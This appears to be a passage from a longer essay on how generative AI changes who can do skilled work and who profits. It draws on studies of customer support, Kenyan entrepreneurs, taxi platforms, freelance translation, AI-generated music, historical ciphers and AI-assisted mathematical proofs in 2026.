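AI made no clear difference to how many novices finished the work in Hong's laboratory trial, but it has helped beginners a great deal in some other jobs. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer-support workers as a large software company gradually gave them an AI assistant. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more problems an hour, while the most skilled fifth resolved no more than before.

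### Two studies with opposite results

The support assistant read each chat and suggested replies, which workers could use, edit or ignore. New workers without it at first resolved about 1.8 problems an hour and took eight to ten months to reach 2.5. Those who had it from the start reached that rate in two months. Workers also seem to have learned from it, because they kept some of their improvement during outages. The best workers' customer ratings fell slightly, perhaps because accepting a suggestion was easier than thinking of a better reply.

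The company did not choose most of these workers at random, but *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a randomized trial among Alibaba's support staff, also found faster chats and higher customer ratings.

In Kenya, stronger performers gained more. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) gave a random subset of 640 entrepreneurs a GPT-4-based assistant for business advice. The published version reports no detectable effect on average revenue or profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have done over 15% better. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, so the difference seems to come from which advice they followed.

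The speed of feedback may explain why the two studies disagree. A support worker usually finds out within the hour whether a reply solved the problem. A shopkeeper who cuts prices on an AI assistant's advice may not know for months whether it was a mistake, so they need good judgment before acting.

Neither study shows who gains across a whole occupation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages or hiring. The company they studied controlled the assistant and kept training it on chats from its best workers, who gained little from using it.

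### Why a smaller gap may not last

*Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) lists ten studies of workers who got AI or similar software. The gap between strong and weak workers narrowed in seven, including the support study, and widened in the three on investment analysis, entrepreneurship and debating. In the paper's model, the same tool can both narrow and widen the gap as it improves.

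Suppose two financial advisers each do calculations and then explain the results to clients. Each adviser's output is the square root of the product of their skills at the two tasks. The weaker adviser has a skill of 4 at both tasks and the stronger has 9 at both. AI can do only the calculations, and each adviser uses it only if it calculates better than they do.

| AI's skill at calculation | Weaker adviser's output | Stronger adviser's output | Gap |
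|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| 9 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| 36 | 12 | 18 | 6 |

A trial of the first AI would find that it narrowed the gap. Once AI calculates better than both advisers, the stronger one's skill with clients applies to a much larger volume of work, and the gap grows beyond where it started. (As a ratio, the gap doesn't grow back. The stronger adviser produces 2.25 times as much without AI and 1.5 times as much with either version.)

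This example assumes that whoever is better at one task is also better at the other. If the weaker adviser were the better calculator, an AI that calculated slightly better than the stronger adviser would help the stronger one first and widen the gap. Benzell and Myers point out that this pattern, in which people better at one task are worse at the other, may be common inside a company even if it is rare in the population. A company that hires people of similar overall ability will tend to have some who are better with numbers and others who are better with clients. A trial inside one company can therefore give the opposite result from a trial across the country.

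Trials also hold the workforce and the job fixed, while employers can change both. Suppose a company has 100 support workers, AI raises their average output by 15%, and customers have no more problems than before. The company then needs only 87 workers. Pay may become more equal among those 87, but the other 13 have lost their jobs, and a study of output per worker would not show that.

The evidence on jobs is mixed. Steele and Cruz describe a study of American payroll data that found that employment fell by up to 13% among early- and mid-career workers in the jobs AI could automate most fully. The economists Lambert and Schindler think remote work explains the fall in entry-level hiring better than AI does, because juniors are harder to train remotely. The two explanations are hard to separate, since the jobs people can do from home are largely the ones AI can do.

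A study of nearly 22,000 companies found that, among those that started paying for AI, the third that spent the most per employee increased their workforce by 10.2% in two years, mainly in entry-level jobs. They were spending only about $33 per employee a month, so Steele and Cruz doubt that AI caused so much hiring. Companies that were about to grow may have bought more software.

### Taxi drivers and the platforms

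Taxi drivers used to need detailed knowledge of their city, but even before chatbots existed, navigation software gave that knowledge to anyone with a phone. A Japanese study that Brynjolfsson and colleagues summarize tested software for another part of the skill, knowing where to look for passengers. The software cut the time drivers spent searching by 5%, and the least skilled drivers gained most.

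Autor and Thompson's model would predict more drivers and lower pay per driver, because navigation software replaced the expert part of the job. But the software wasn't the only thing that let more people become drivers. Many cities limited the number of taxis, and ride-hailing companies such as Uber grew partly by operating outside those limits.

Ride-hailing companies now control much of the work because they connect drivers with passengers, not because they own the navigation software. A driver can switch to another map in seconds but can't easily take the passengers along. Passengers open the app with the most drivers, and drivers need the app with the most passengers, which favors a few large platforms. A platform can set the fare, choose who gets each trip and remove a driver. If it raises its share of a $20 fare from $5 to $7, the driver's share falls by 13%, from $15 to $13, even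 though driving has become no easier.

This fits the view that automating one step of the work makes the next step scarce, since finding passengers became more valuable than knowing the streets. The platforms' capital also mattered, but they used it to gain customers rather than to get more computing power than everyone else.

### Writers, translators and illustrators

Freelance job postings in writing and programming fell by about 21% soon after AI became able to write, according to a 2025 study by Demirci and colleagues, as reported by Steele and Cruz. That figure doesn't measure pay or cover translators and illustrators. It could overstate how much freelancers lost if clients rehired the same freelancers without posting a job, or understate it if the remaining jobs paid less.

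A freelancer can lose income even if pay per day stays the same. Suppose a translator charges $1,000 for a manual that takes five days. AI then produces a draft, and correcting it takes two days and pays $400. The translator still earns $200 a day, but needs two and a half times as many manuals to stay busy. Some clients who could never afford a translation will now order one, but many of them may use the AI draft without paying a translator to correct it.

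How well a freelancer is protected from AI competition probably depends on whether the client can judge the work. Someone who commissions a poster can judge an AI-made picture by looking at it, but someone who commissions a translation usually can't read one of the two languages, so they can't tell whether a contract still means the same thing. Translators of contracts and medical instructions can therefore sell assurance that the meaning is right, which illustrators mostly can't. This doesn't help translators with menus or casual emails, where a mistake does little harm and an AI translation is good enough.

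The ability to do these threshold tasks has spread to nearly everyone. Most of the gain goes to customers, because several companies sell models that write and translate well. Each company controls its own model, but a small business that dislikes one can easily try another.

### Ninety thousand songs a day

AI has also made songs easy to produce. According to Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026), the streaming service receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. Yet these tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams. In 2025, up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent, as when someone uses software to play tracks and collect the royalties. If that share still holds, real people listening to AI-generated tracks may account for as little as 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams on Deezer.

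The number of tracks is a poor measure of the number of new musicians. A total of 90,000 tracks could come from 90,000 people uploading one song each or from 90 people uploading 1,000 each. Either way, production has grown far faster than the audience, because listeners have no more hours in the day than before.

Musicians on streaming services compete for listeners' time, and those with a following have a large advantage. Deezer also labels AI-made tracks and leaves them out of its recommendations, so their low share of streams doesn't prove that listeners dislike them. If Deezer recommended them like any other music, more people might listen, and human musicians could lose income.

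The tracks also compete elsewhere. A café that needs background music may not care who made it, and a composer who writes music for advertisements could lose work without the loss appearing in streaming figures.

### Ciphers that anyone could solve

In the autumn of 2026, people with ordinary access to AI solved dozens of historical ciphers. The best known is an 1809 letter to Marshal Marmont, one of Napoleon's generals, that described the positions of French and allied troops. Carter Church, an engineer at the security company SentinelOne, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra one prompt and one image and had the text six hours later, according to Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*.

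The image was a blurry scan from a 1969 journal. The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026) notes that the model both transcribed the marks and broke the code, jobs normally done by different specialists. Church works with AI professionally but needed to learn "very little" about code-breaking or the period, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026).

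Part of the explanation is that attention was scarce, as Ptacek described in security. Deciphering the letter without digital tools could have taken weeks, according to The Straits Times, and Church said that historians had more important problems. The letter was in a public online archive, so an amateur could try without anyone's permission.

The solution was also easy to check. The mathematician Claude Shannon showed in 1949 roughly how many letters of coded text it takes to leave only one plausible key:

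n = K / D.

K is the number of bits needed to specify the key, and D is the number of bits by which each letter of ordinary language is predictable. For a cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another, K is about 88 and D is about 3.2 in English, so 28 letters are usually enough. Marmont's cipher was more complicated and needed more text, but the letter ran to two dozen lines, so a wrong key would almost certainly have produced nonsense.

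Schneier (2026), in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, reports that Claude Fable 5.1 solved a 370-year-old cipher in 44 minutes, but a reader's comment links to an attempted refutation. The cipher is only two lines long, and solutions to short ciphers are harder to check because several keys may give readable text.

Satoshi Tomokiyo, a patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said that AI had solved most of them in about a month. Hardly any money was involved, and the reward for solving a cipher was mostly the satisfaction of being first. A fellow code-breaker told Tomokiyo, "I feel useless." Amateurs gained the ability to solve these ciphers, but skilled hobbyists lost much of the satisfaction that had made their skill worth having.

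Historians may have gained more. An AI system has transcribed 14,600 pages of medieval records from Notre Dame Cathedral, which would have taken several decades by hand. People still have to decide what questions to ask of the text, so in this case automating transcription has made the next step more valuable.

### Proofs that came from inside the laboratories

The most famous mathematical results of the same autumn came from people at AI companies. In September, OpenAI used an unreleased model to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof that a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down in finite time.

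*AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* (Conover, 2026) reports that OpenAI put thousands of agents on the problem. They finished in about 88 hours and wrote about 130 billion tokens. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, estimates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI's agents wrote on all the problems they attempted would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. By the same calculation, Navier–Stokes alone would cost $6.5 million, more than the $1 million prize for solving it. A single copy of Astra writing 100 tokens a second for six hours would cost about $108. This is a rough guide to the cost of Church's cipher because it excludes input tokens, but even if the cipher cost ten times that, the Navier–Stokes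 proof would have cost about 6,000 times as much as the cipher.

Cost and access explain why an outsider solved the cipher and a laboratory solved Navier–Stokes. Few individuals could pay $6.5 million, and those who could had no way to buy the model. Ease of checking explains why AI could solve both problems, but it doesn't explain this difference, because a computer can check both answers.

But experts also made progress without a large budget or a secret model. Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on the problem for almost a year with Claude and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. They had a breakthrough on August 15. OpenAI started its own work on September 1 after hearing a rumor that it later traced to them. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the pair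 announced a stronger result than OpenAI's in November. Expert direction could apparently replace much of the computing power, but it couldn't match the speed OpenAI got from thousands of agents.

Their experience also shows a risk of depending on a competitor's tools. OpenAI said that it and its agents had seen none of the pair's unpublished work, but it couldn't rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Willison suggests that a rumor of a solution may now be enough to make someone spend millions to get there first. If so, researchers have good reason to keep their progress private, but those who use a rival's service can't be sure it stays private.

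On the same day in November, Alpöge announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that several checking programs accepted every step. Meanwhile, people were still reading a 900-page proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI.

Although checking a proof had become fast, understanding one was still slow. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version people could read passed 250,000 pages. Mathematicians value a proof largely for ideas they can use elsewhere, and someone still has to find those ideas in the proof.

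An outsider probably couldn't have repeated either result that autumn. That may change quickly, as it has in security, once comparable models go on sale and prices fall. By then, however, someone else will already have solved the problem, and an outsider who solves it again won't become famous for it.

### What each view gets wrong

The cases divide differently on ability, earnings and control. Some entries on earnings are inferences, because few of the studies measured pay.

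| | Who can do the work | Who earns from it | Who controls the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | Beginners become competent sooner | Not measured | The employer |
| Small businesses in Kenya | Anyone can get advice, but stronger owners use it better | Stronger owners may gain while weaker ones lose | The developer of the model |
| Taxi driving | Many more people | Probably platforms and passengers more than experienced drivers | Platforms control access to passengers |
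| Freelance writing and translation | Nearly anyone, for simple texts | Customers save money, and writers get fewer jobs | Several competing developers |
| Music | Nearly anyone | Mostly musicians who already have listeners | Streaming services decide what to recommend |
| Historical ciphers | Amateurs with a public model | Almost nobody | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Leading mathematical problems | AI companies and a few experts | Mainly reputation, for the companies and their mathematicians | The companies that hold unreleased models |

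The view that capability goes to those with capital fits mathematics, including the RSA records, but it is wrong about historical ciphers. OpenAI could have spent millions on deciphering Marmont's letter and would have found the same troop positions. The view is also wrong about music so far, because anyone can pay to make thousands of tracks and still have no listeners.

AI spread capability to amateurs in ciphers and simple translations, but not among business owners in Kenya, where weaker owners ended up worse off despite having the same assistant as stronger ones. Even when new taxi drivers or songwriters can do work that used to need more skill, they may still earn very little from it.

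The view that scarcity moves to the next step explains taxis and music best, but we can't use it to predict which step will be next. Computers checked the Riemann proof in a day, though in 2025 it was reasonable to expect checking to be the bottleneck. People who do the scarce work also don't necessarily earn more for it. Mathematicians may spend years making sense of the proof's 17 million lines, most of them probably on their existing salaries.
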